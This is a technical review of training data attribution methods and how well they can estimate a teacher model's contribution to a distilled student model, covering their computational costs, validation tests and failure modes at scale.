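An influence function uses only the finished student's parameters, so it doesn't account for when the student saw the teacher's text or how later training changed that text's effect. Some other attribution methods account for these with repeated training runs or saved checkpoints, while others give rougher estimates with less computation. Most methods score each training example, and a teacher's total is usually the sum of the scores of the examples it wrote. That sum measures different things in different methods, and in some it means very little.

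### Fitting a predictor to many training runs

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treat the result of training as something to predict from the list of examples the model trained on:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing, say, half of the examples.
2. Train a fresh model on each subset and record its result on a test question.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the result from which examples were present, with one weight per example.
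4. Check the formula on subsets held back from the fit.

The weights are the attribution scores. The fit pushes most of them to zero, on the assumption that few training examples matter for any one question. The same trained models can be reused for any number of questions.

This method is very expensive. For one dataset of 50,000 small images, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of the data, which was feasible only because each took 17 seconds on one chip. At the $82,000 DeepSeek spent on training R1 from its base model, the same number of runs would cost about $25 billion. Scoring groups of examples is far cheaper. A developer that splits its data into ten groups has only eleven numbers to estimate (ten weights and a starting value), so a few dozen runs might be enough.

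The weights also depend on which subsets the analyst draws. In the invented example, the student scores 40 with neither teacher's data, 60 with A's, 58 with B's and 62 with both. The best linear fit to these four results starts at 44 and adds 12 for A and 10 for B. It predicts that dropping A's data from the full set would lower the score by 12 points, but the true drop is 4. The weights here are the Shapley values, because the fit averages over cases with and without the other teacher. An analyst who wants to estimate the loss from removing data should draw subsets that leave out only a little of it.

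Datamodels describe what a training recipe produces on average, so two students trained on the same data with different seeds would get the same attribution scores, even if one happened to learn more from the teacher.

### Following the training run

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which tracks the loss on a test example during training. If each training step uses one example, TracIn credits that example with the fall in test loss at that step. The credits add up exactly to the total fall over the run.

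Doing this literally would mean choosing the test before training and measuring the loss at every step, so the practical version uses saved checkpoints. A step on example z moves the parameters by −η grad L(z, θ), where η is the step size. The loss on test example t then falls by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. The score of z is therefore

Σ η grad L(t, θ) · grad L(z, θ), summed over the saved checkpoints.

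This requires a gradient for every scored example at every checkpoint, so ten checkpoints take about as much work as ten passes of training. The scores also depend on which checkpoints the developer saved. On handwritten digits, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than those from the last checkpoint did, because gradients shrink as the loss levels off.

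An analyst adds up the scores of a teacher's examples to get the teacher's total. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) gives this sum for whole datasets and warns that a few outliers with very large gradients can inflate it. The total estimates how much the test loss fell while the student was training on the teacher's text, not how the loss would change if the student were trained without that text. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage when the data contains near-copies, because removing any one of them can have no effect. But the credit depends on the order of training. If the student saw all of teacher A's data before any of teacher B's, A would get nearly all the credit for skills that both teach.

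In-run Data Shapley, a method from Jiachen Wang and colleagues, divides the fall in test loss at each training step among the examples in that step's batch. Under a linear approximation, the examples' effects add up, so each example's Shapley value is the dot product of its gradient with the test gradient, the quantity TracIn uses. A more elaborate version also accounts for overlap between examples in the same batch. Computing the scores during training adds little computation, but the developer has to choose the tests in advance or repeat the run. The method only varies the examples within single steps, so adding up the scores of a teacher's examples does not give the teacher's Shapley share of the finished student's ability, such as A's 12 points in the invented example. Calculating that share requires comparing students trained from the start on different sources.

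#### Carrying an effect forward

TracIn credits each step as if its effect lasted unchanged to the end of training. Unrolled differentiation tracks how later steps change that effect. Suppose leaving out an example at one step shifts the parameters by d. The shift changes the next step's gradient by about H d, where H is the curvature of the loss, so after that step the shift is about d − ηH d, where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each step preserves 90 percent of the shift, and only 12 percent is left after 20 steps. In a direction where the loss is flat, the whole shift remains. Unrolled differentiation therefore gives little credit to an early example whose effect later training would have produced anyway.

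Exact unrolling needs the model's state at every training step, which is too much to store for a large run. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes SOURCE, which splits the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as steady within each. The paper used six checkpoints. The formula resembles an influence function and uses the same EK-FAC approximation, but it has to be evaluated at several checkpoints, so it takes several times as much computation. But SOURCE doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, and the segments can be separate stages such as pretraining and fine-tuning. It scores individual examples, and the analyst adds up the scores of a teacher's outputs to get the teacher's total.

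#### Differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the approximation. It starts from the gradient of the capability measure f at the final parameters and works backwards through training. At each step, it reloads the saved state and the batch, then calculates how each example in the batch affected f through that step and how f depends on the state before that step. Adding up an example's effects across all steps gives the exact rate at which f changes with that example's weight. The underlying algorithm, from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), saves memory by recomputing states when it needs them.

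MAGIC computes the rate exactly, but predicting the effect of removing data completely still requires extrapolating linearly from it. The predictions get worse as the share of removed data grows, which is a drawback when a teacher wrote much of the fine-tuning data. The method also holds the seed and the data order fixed, so, unlike datamodels, it describes one particular student. It also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the gradient only slightly. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, but Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting from a model already trained for a few hundred steps fixed this. That suits fine-tuning, where the student is already pretrained.

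One MAGIC backward pass takes three to five times as much compute as training and gives every example's score for one f. An ablation takes one extra training run per seed, so for a single teacher, MAGIC takes more compute than the ablation whose result it predicts. MAGIC makes sense when an analyst wants to compare, say, 50 parts of the teacher data, because the same pass covers all of them.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) notes that differentiation is linear, so one pass can handle any weighted combination of test questions, including a benchmark average. Results for individual questions don't require a pass each, because they can be estimated from a few well-chosen combinations. The larger of the paper's two test models was a language model with 92 million parameters, so the method is unproven at the scale of the models in dispute.

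### Comparing compressed gradients

Other methods reduce the computation by compressing the gradients. *TRAK* (2023) multiplies each example's gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. These lists can replace the full gradients because random compression roughly preserves dot products. TRAK then rescales them to reduce the weight of directions shared by many training examples, and compares each training example with the test question. It treats the model as approximately linear near its trained parameters, and usually averages the results over several models or checkpoints.

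Compressing gradients too much hides the effect being measured. The error in comparing the directions of two gradients is about 1/√k when each is compressed to k numbers. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, puts the error at 0.09 for 128 numbers, about as large as the effects being studied. With 4,096 numbers, it falls to about 0.016.

LoGra compresses gradients with less computation and memory. Like K-FAC, it handles the signals entering a layer and the gradients at its outputs separately, and it compresses each part. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, compressing the full gradient to 4,096 numbers takes a random matrix with about 4 billion entries. LoGra reduces each part to 64 numbers, which also gives 4,096 (64 × 64), using two matrices with 128,000 entries in total.

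TrackStar applies the same idea to pretraining data and also scales the compressed gradients to equal length, which stops outliers from dominating a search for influential documents. But the scaling discards information about how strongly each example affected the student, so adding up TrackStar scores would not give a meaningful total for a teacher's influence. TRAK and LoGra scores can be added, though the sums miss overlap between examples.

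All three methods need about one gradient per training example, or several if the analyst uses multiple checkpoints. The analyst can store the compressed gradients and reuse them for new questions, but they can take up a lot of space. If a student has 200 layers like the one above and each number takes two bytes, the compressed gradients for 800,000 fine-tuning examples take up about 1.3 terabytes.

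### Recovering effects from overlapping subsets

STRIDE, which Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, introduced in June 2026, resembles pooled blood testing. A laboratory can mix samples from many people and, if few are infected, work out who they are from the results for overlapping pools. STRIDE assumes in the same way that only a few training examples matter for any one answer:

1. Assign every training example to several random subsets.
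2. For each subset, train a small add-on that adjusts the frozen student's output. The add-on should improve predictions on the subset and leave predictions on other text alone.
3. Apply each add-on to a test question and record how much the loss changes.
4. Find a sparse set of example scores that accounts for all the changes.

If 50 examples out of 11.4 million matter, about 1,000 subsets should be enough. For a model with 1.38 billion parameters, the whole process took 9.9 hours on one chip, compared with an estimated 52 hours for LoGra.

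The procedure trains no separate models on the subsets, although Dagli and colleagues describe the add-ons as mimicking such models. An add-on shows how extra training on a subset would change the finished student, which may differ from what the student would lose if it had never seen that subset. The sparsity assumption also suits distillation poorly, because a teacher may improve a student's mathematics a little through each of 100,000 solutions, and a method that sets most small effects to zero could miss much of the total. Training one add-on on all of the teacher data would give a group score directly, but it would still measure the effect of extra training.

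### Why similarity search is not attribution

Searching the training data for text that resembles the student's answers takes much less compute. It can find candidates for closer study, but it doesn't show that the text had any effect.

Dagli and colleagues tested this by adding copies of mathematics problems to a model's fine-tuning data. AirRep, which compares numerical representations of texts, found the copy for 89.8 percent of the problems the model had memorised and for 94.2 percent of those it had not. AirRep was therefore finding matching text regardless of what the model had learned from it.

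The problem is worse with a teacher, because capable models often solve tasks in similar ways. A search of the teacher's outputs could find close matches for a model's answers even if the model had never trained on those outputs. It could also miss real influence, such as when a student learns to check its work from the teacher's mathematics solutions and then does the same in programming.

Gradient methods can have the same bias. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, review evidence that influence scores for a single test example often favour training text with the same words. They replace f with the strength of a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a concept, such as "evil". Removing the examples that scored highest on this measure and retraining worked better than doing the same with ordinary influence functions, and took almost the same compute.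 A shortcut that measures only how strongly each training text activates the direction was 20 times faster, but it also gives high scores to text that the model would have written anyway and had little to learn from. An analyst studying distillation could try the full method with a direction that represents self-checking.

### Students trained with reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, the student trains on its own attempts, so there may be no teacher text to score. The teacher's effect comes from earlier stages, which shape those attempts.

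Measuring only the fine-tuned checkpoint can mislead, as the reversal in DeepSeek's AIME results showed. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Models fine-tuned on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5 percent lower than models fine-tuned on repeated ones, but did better after reinforcement learning. *Behavior Injection* (2025) also found that differently prepared fine-tuning data led to different gains from the same reinforcement learning.

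#### Carrying scores back through a later stage

For two supervised stages, a formula already exists. Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, traced a fine-tuned model's predictions back to its pretraining data. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, extended this to language models in which fine-tuning changes every parameter. They suppose that fine-tuning also pulls the parameters back towards their pretrained values with strength α. A shift d in the pretrained parameters then shifts the fine-tuned ones by

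α (H + αI)⁻¹ d,

where H is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. (Their published formula omits the first α, a constant that doesn't affect rankings.)

Ordinary fine-tuning has no such pull, so the analyst has to choose α afterwards. If the curvature is 1, an α of 0.1 implies that 9 percent of the shift survives fine-tuning, and an α of 10 implies that 91 percent does. A ranking of documents may still be usable if α is chosen poorly, but a teacher's total would not be. The formula also assumes a fixed fine-tuning dataset, which reinforcement learning does not have.

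#### Old attempts or new ones

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two quantities an analyst might estimate when a model generates its own data. Replay trains the altered model on the original model's attempts, while recollection lets the altered model make its own. The two quantities are the same with a fixed dataset, but they can differ greatly when the model generates the data, and Rege gives an example in which they have opposite signs.

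In the earlier example, a student solves 20 percent of hard problems with teacher data and 1 percent without it. Replay would train the weaker student on the stronger one's successful attempts, so it would still get much of the teacher's benefit. Recollection would train it on its own attempts, nearly all of which fail. Measuring the teacher data's contribution therefore requires recollection. Rege proves that replays alone cannot, in general, determine that contribution, however many the analyst runs.

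In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate both parts. Their formula tracks the effect of one attempt through later updates, as unrolling does, and adds a term for the change in what the model samples next. In tests on two simulated robots over two rounds of training, the extra term made almost no difference. They then dropped it and used the simpler formula to discard harmful attempts while training a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to be less toxic, which made training more than three times as fast on average.

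That result does not justify ignoring the sampling term for a teacher. Removing one attempt out of thousands barely changes what a model does next, but removing all the teacher data may change nearly every attempt. Liu and colleagues caution that the term may be larger in other settings.

#### A test with a known cause

Nautiyal tested several gradient methods on a behaviour with a known origin. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first from ten fine-tuning examples and then from a bonus during early reinforcement learning. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the attempts that earned the bonus and retraining reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random attempts had no effect. A good method should therefore identify the attempts that earned the bonus as a cause of the behaviour.

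The methods picked out these attempts more than four times as often as chance would. But ranking the training steps by gradient size, which ignores the behaviour, worked about as well, and beat every other method with two of the three seeds. The training algorithm, the same one used for DeepSeek's R1, learns only from groups of attempts with unequal rewards. The bonus made rewards unequal, so the steps where it was given had larger gradients. The methods had therefore mostly found the steps at which the model was learning anything. When Nautiyal scored individual attempts, the results changed between seeds, and even between fresh samples from the same model.

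Other recent work uses attribution to choose training data. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) filters a language model's attempts with gradient scores similar to TracIn's, and *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) estimates influence from attempts collected earlier. A filter can be useful even when many individual scores are wrong, as long as it improves training on average, but measuring a teacher's contribution requires an accurate total. None of these studies estimates how all of a teacher's fine-tuning data affects the model after reinforcement learning and checks the estimate against retraining, so an ablation is still the better option.

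### Choosing a method

An ablation remains the first choice for measuring a single teacher's contribution if the developer cooperates. Attribution scores can help decide which parts of the teacher data to ablate.

Open libraries make the gradient methods easier to run. Bergson (2026) collects full or compressed gradients and stores them for reuse. dattri-LLM, described in *DATTRI-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), can capture gradients from an existing training program, including one for reinforcement learning, without changes to its training loop. Its developers ran it on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four chips. But their timing runs covered only about 260,000 tokens (512 sequences of 512 tokens), while DeepSeek's distilled students trained on 4.3 billion.

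Without the training data, an analyst can still collect new text from the teacher and compute its gradients at the student's published weights. This estimates how training on more of that text would change the student now, but not how the original text affected it.

| Access | Usable methods | Rough cost | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, code and checkpoints | Ablation | One run per arm and seed, including later stages | What would the student lose if the developer removed or replaced the teacher data? |
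| Data, code and checkpoints | Datamodels fitted to groups | Dozens of runs | How much does each group add on average, across many mixtures of data? |
| Data, code and checkpoints | MAGIC | Three to five runs per capability | How would small changes in any part of the data affect this particular student? |
| Data, code and checkpoints | SOURCE | Several times an influence function | Roughly what would removal do, allowing for separate supervised stages? |
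| Data, code and checkpoints | TracIn, in-run Shapley | From a small addition to training up to one pass over the data per checkpoint | Which examples lowered the test loss as the student trained? |
| Data and final weights | Influence functions, TRAK, LoGra, TrackStar, STRIDE | About one pass over the data, plus setup | Which examples probably mattered most to the finished student? |
| Weights only | Gradients on newly collected teacher text; comparison with the base model, if published | Small | What would more teacher text do now, and how far has the student moved from its base? |
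| Interface only | None of these; only benchmarks and provenance tests | The price of the queries | How capable is the student, and did it train on the teacher's outputs? |

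## Testing attribution scores, and how they behave in large models

An attribution score predicts the result of a training run that nobody has carried out. Researchers have long questioned how often such predictions are right. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) reported that influence estimates were often wrong for deep networks. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao, Li and Sun, 2024) concluded that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that removing or upweighting the examples an influence function picks often has little more effect than doing the same to random examples.

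MAGIC, the method that differentiates through the whole training run, has much better published scores. Ilyas and Engstrom trained Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, on instruction data, then retrained it repeatedly, leaving out a different random 1 percent of the data each time. The correlation between MAGIC's predicted test losses and the actual ones was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. For a small image classifier, the correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for existing methods. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, whereas the other methods' had to be rescaled before they could be compared with the actual losses.

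This was a favourable test because the subsets were small and random, unlike a teacher's data, and the retraining kept the same seed and data order. A good result on one test may be weak evidence of how a method will do on another.

### Three ways to test a score

#### Removing the whole group

The most direct test of an attribution method is to predict how far a capability score will fall without the teacher's data, then train the student without that data and compare. *GUDA* (2026), a study of image generators, defines a group's influence as the effect of training without that group, which matches the contribution under removal. If a method predicts a fall of 10 points and the score falls by 4, the prediction is off by 6 points, however well the method ranks individual examples.

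An analyst who has retrained the student without the teacher's data no longer needs the prediction, so the test is useful for checking a method on smaller students or other groups of data before relying on it where retraining is too expensive. The test should cover several groups of data, as Koh and colleagues' test with crowdworkers did, because one correct prediction could be luck.

#### The linear datamodeling score

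The linear datamodeling score uses many random subsets instead of the group in question. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, call it a standard metric. The calculation has five steps:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, often containing half of the examples each.
2. Retrain the model on each subset with several seeds, and average the results on a test question.
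3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of its examples. The sum is the method's prediction.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and again by actual result, and compute the rank correlation.
5. Average the correlations over all the test questions.

If d is the difference between a subset's two ranks, and there are no ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 Σ d² / [M(M² − 1)], summed over the M subsets.

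Suppose a method ranks five subsets 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and retraining ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four subsets are off by one place, so Σ d² is 4 and the score is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Perfect predictions would score 1, and predictions unrelated to the results would score about 0.

A high linear datamodeling score is weaker evidence about a teacher's contribution than it looks, partly because it depends only on ranks. Doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged. In the invented example with two teachers, the best linear fit predicts scores of 44 with neither teacher's data, 54 with B's alone, 56 with A's alone and 66 with both. The actual scores are 40, 58, 60 and 62. The fit gets the order right, so its linear datamodeling score is a perfect 1, even though it predicts a loss of 12 points from removing A's data when both are present and the actual loss is 4.

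Random subsets also vary little in how much teacher data they contain. Suppose a teacher wrote 100,000 of a student's 800,000 fine-tuning examples. A random half of the data will almost always contain between 49,500 and 50,500 of them. Models retrained on such halves therefore reveal little about a student that has seen none of the teacher's examples. An analyst can avoid this by drawing subsets that include or leave out whole groups of examples.

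*Concept-TRAK* (2025) describes a similar problem in image generators. In one collection of face photographs, many features appear in more than half of the images. A model can learn to draw a feature from only a few examples, and plenty remain after half of the data is removed, so each image's influence seems small. The effect of removing images can rise sharply once enough of them are gone. The same could happen with thousands of a teacher's solutions that all demonstrate the same habit.

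Finally, the test only covers predictions made by adding up individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the test cannot distinguish two predictors that assign the same individual scores but disagree about joint effects.

#### Retrieving known sources

Retrieval is the test that takes the least compute, because it doesn't require repeated retraining. Researchers take an answer for which they know the supporting training texts, often because they planted them, and check whether the attribution method ranks those texts near the top. *Bergson* (2026) offers a test of this kind for models too large to retrain many times.

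A method that passes a retrieval test may still fail the whole-group test. Retrieval finds relevant texts, but how much those texts contributed depends on what the student could have learned from the rest of its training data. If a student has two copies of A's data, a good retrieval method finds both, even though removing either one alone changes nothing.

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, by Rosser and Lee, shows the gap. They mixed 6,000 harmless examples with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which can make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too. They used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove before retraining.

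| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC influence function | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Similarity of shifts in the model's internal activity | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Simple classifier applied to internal activity | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| A language model that read every example | 97.3% | 0.00% |
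| Known labels | 100% | 0.00% |

EK-FAC found more of the bad examples than the method that compared shifts in internal activity, but removing the examples it chose left about twice as much misbehaviour as removing those the other method chose. Some of that difference may be chance. Even so, an analyst who looked only at how many bad examples each method found would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

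### Removing the highest-scoring examples

In their main experiment, Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviours that an open 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, appeared to pick up in fine-tuning. These included bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored about 25,000 fine-tuning examples with several attribution methods, then retrained the model without the top-scoring 10 or 25 percent. This generally reduced the behaviours no more than removing the same number of random examples. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top 10 percent did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often.

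The exception was refusing harmful requests. Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced refusals, and adding such examples to training data that otherwise contained only coding problems restored them. Most of the other behaviours appeared even when the model trained on coding problems alone. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them in mid-training, as parts of an assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning on chat data makes them appear.

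If they are right, the fine-tuning examples contributed little to those behaviours, and it would be a mistake to read a high attribution score as evidence that they contributed much. The same could happen with distillation. A student may learn from a teacher's text in mid-training to check its work, and then do so after fine-tuning on almost any data. Scores computed only for the fine-tuning data would point to the wrong examples.

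Luo and colleagues tested deletion on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used an influence function to find the 2.5 percent of fine-tuning examples predicted to most encourage a model to decline unanswerable questions, and the 2.5 percent predicted to most discourage it. Deleting either set, or doubling its weight, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. But when they kept the questions and rewrote the answers, the model's behaviour shifted strongly in the intended direction, more than when they rewrote random examples.

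They found the same contrast for refusing harmful requests. On HarmBench, a test of such refusals, the unaltered 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.841. Deleting either the supposedly most helpful examples or the supposedly most harmful ones lowered the score to 0.825, and deleting random ones lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the answers in the supposedly helpful examples to discourage refusal lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples.

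Influence functions can thus find examples where a different answer would have changed the student greatly. But the size of that change doesn't measure the teacher's contribution, because a developer without the teacher's answers would have used other answers or none, not answers written to teach the opposite. In a dispute, a rewriting experiment could therefore make a teacher's data look far more important than it was.

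### Why the scores go wrong

Some errors arise because the formula describes a different training procedure from the one the developer used. Methods that follow the training run usually assume plain gradient descent, but developers mostly use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for AdamW and tested both it and the plain version against the actual change in loss after leaving one example out of one training step and repeating the rest of the run.

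| Model and training data | Step size | Correlation, plain formula | Correlation, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encyclopaedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, encyclopaedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instruction data | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instruction data | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Most of the remaining error came from approximating a curved response with a straight line at every step. This error grew with the step size and the amount of training still to come. The estimates are therefore least reliable for examples a student sees early, which is a problem when a teacher's text comes before a long run of reinforcement learning, as Kimi K2.5's did for Inkling. The benchmark is also a much narrower test than removing a teacher's data from the whole run, so even a correlation of 0.842 would not show that a teacher's total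 is accurate.

A different error arises when many documents contain the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, which it could have learned only from the planted documents. For each fact, they measured recall, the share of the fact's N supporting documents that a method ranked in its top N. When they raised N from 1 to 50 on one task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions drove TRAK's recall to nearly zero. A plain keyword search did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

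The useful evidence was in a few tokens of each document, so averaging over the whole document obscured it. The ordinary loss, −log p, where p is the probability the student gives a token, made this worse. Its gradient equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], so when the student has learned a token well enough that p is 0.99, the ordinary gradient is only a hundredth as large. Switching to the log-odds gradient and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

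The log-odds gradient also helped in a test with retraining. Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents from a separate collection of facts, retrained with eight seeds, and measured the drop in factual accuracy. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell 8 percent with TRAK's usual scores and 40 percent with the log-odds gradient. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30 to 46 percent when they combined both changes. However, all the answers in the controlled test were single tokens, and a long worked solution may have useful evidence in many places.

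### Whether high-scoring examples have the relevant property

Sindlinger and colleagues examined the kind of text that influence functions find in pretraining data. They removed every sentence they could find with a particular property, such as a grammatical construction or a statement linking two named entities, and trained models with and without those sentences. They kept only the test questions that the model trained on all the data got right and the other got wrong, because the removed sentences should have mattered for those questions.

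The results varied widely between properties. With the largest body of training text, 5.6 billion tokens, up to 86 percent of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the right construction for phrases such as "there are few cars". For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was 30 percent, compared with 100 percent for keyword search. For facts, the best figures were 35 percent with one training collection and 26 percent with another.

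Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is right and "the boy hurt herself" is wrong. For facts in the model trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities and 19 percent mentioned both. Removing the sentences that supported a fact lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, from 20.5 percent, so the model could often get the answer right from other evidence.

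So in distillation, a teacher's share of the highest-scoring examples does not measure its share of the contribution. The student may have learned the same skill indirectly from text by other authors, and that text might have been enough without the teacher's. The experiments used small models and one seed, so the percentages may not hold for larger students.

### Disagreement between methods

If several methods gave similar answers, their individual weaknesses would matter less. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, separate models that measure similarity of meaning, or word overlap.

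Agreement between these families was low. Rankings based on gradients barely correlated with rankings based on similarity of meaning. Even two gradient-based methods, plain gradient similarity and an influence function, had a negligible correlation across the full rankings.

Schoenegger and Roth then tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, only pairings of word overlap with similarity of meaning exceeded 65 percent. These patterns were similar across student models.

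Low agreement does not show which method is wrong, and Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models to find out. Other benchmarks don't answer the question either. Yu and colleagues note that keyword search beats gradient methods in some published tests and loses in others, and that the tests differ in too many ways to explain why.

This disagreement between methods allows selective reporting. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and choose the one that supports the claim they want to make about influence. They would not need to tamper with any scores. An accused developer could report a method that gives the teacher's data a low total, while its accuser could report one that gives a high total.

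An analyst can also choose the settings within a method. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) finds that tuning these settings with the linear datamodeling score requires too much computation to be practical. An analyst should fix the method and its settings before seeing the totals, or report results for a range of methods and settings. Choi and colleagues caution against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples, especially where the consequences are serious, and that caution applies even when nobody has acted in bad faith.

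### What changes in larger models

Across the four models that Grosse and colleagues studied, the highest-scoring texts were more abstractly related to the prompt in larger models. These texts often shared only words or short phrases with the prompt in the smallest model, but were more often about the same idea in the largest. Influence between languages also grew stronger with model size. At every size, however, a text's influence fell to nearly zero when it gave the key phrases in reverse order.

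These findings describe which texts scored highest, not what retraining would have changed. If they are right, a large student could learn more than a small one from a teacher's solutions to problems that look nothing like the test. Searching for shared words would then miss more of the teacher's contribution in larger students, and attribution scores from a small proxy model might identify the wrong texts.

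Retrieval is also difficult in large models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and others, who used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents that supported a fact ranked in the top 500 by score in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

Direct checks by retraining have mostly used much smaller models:

| Check | Largest model in the studies above |
|---|---|
| Linear datamodeling score with hundreds of subsets | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters |
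| Leaving one example out of one training step | Llama 3.2-1B, about 1 billion |
| Predicting the loss after removing a random 1 percent | Gemma-2B, about 2 billion |
| Removing the highest-scoring fine-tuning examples | OLMo models, 7 billion |

Vary and colleagues got a linear datamodeling score of 0.464 for EK-FAC on GPT-2 small, even after averaging its attribution scores over ten models. To study the test itself, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 400 subsets with 20 seeds each, for a total of 8,000 runs. Researchers often reuse the results of such runs. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) proposes a method for large language models, but its retraining check uses GPT-2 and another group's published results for 100 subsets.

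The checks stop there because of cost. DeepSeek spent $82,000 training R1 from its base model. At that price per run, a test with 100 subsets and five seeds each would take 500 runs and cost $41 million. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, about 140 times as many as the largest models in the table. None of these studies predicted the loss from removing all of a teacher's data from the training set of a model that size and then checked the prediction by retraining, let alone for a model that had also gone through reinforcement learning.

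### Random variation between runs

Results vary between seeds, so a contribution is a distribution rather than a single number. In the invented example, suppose scores average 62 with A's data and 58 without it, with a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds in each case. If the variation follows a bell curve, a single run with A's data would score lower than a single run without it about 8 percent of the time, even though the data raises the average score by 4 points.

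How much of this variation matters depends on the dispute. If the dispute is about one released student that scored 62, that score is fixed and only the alternative's score varies, so the contribution has a mean of 4 points and a standard deviation of 2. If the dispute is about how much A's data helps developers in general, both scores vary and the standard deviation is about 2.8.

Ilyas and Engstrom make a similar distinction by dividing a method's expected squared error into two parts:

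(prediction − average result)² + variance of the results between runs.

A better method can reduce the first part but not the second. MAGIC's near-perfect correlations are possible only because fixing the seed and data order removes the second part. An analyst making a claim about the training recipe would have to average over several seeds.

The average can also hide an effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how the whole distribution of results depends on the data, and finds training examples that greatly change the distribution without necessarily changing its mean. Suppose every student trained without a teacher's data scores 60, while half of those trained with it score 50 and half score 70. The data's average contribution is zero, but a developer that trains four students with it and releases the best has a 94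 percent chance of releasing one that scores 70.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also show that influence functions arise from this approach as a limit of unrolled differentiation, without assuming that the loss has a single lowest point. This gives the formula a better justification in neural networks, but does not make its estimates accurate for large groups.

Random variation affects the tests of attribution methods too. Let λ be the variance between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance between the subsets' average results. With R runs per subset, Vary and colleagues show that the measured correlation is about

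ρ / √(1 + λ/R),

where ρ is the correlation that would remain without this noise. They estimated λ at 3.43 for an image classifier trained from scratch and 0.39 for fine-tuned GPT-2. A perfect method would therefore score only about 0.48 on the classifier with one run per subset, and 0.77 with five. On GPT-2 it would score about 0.85 and 0.96.

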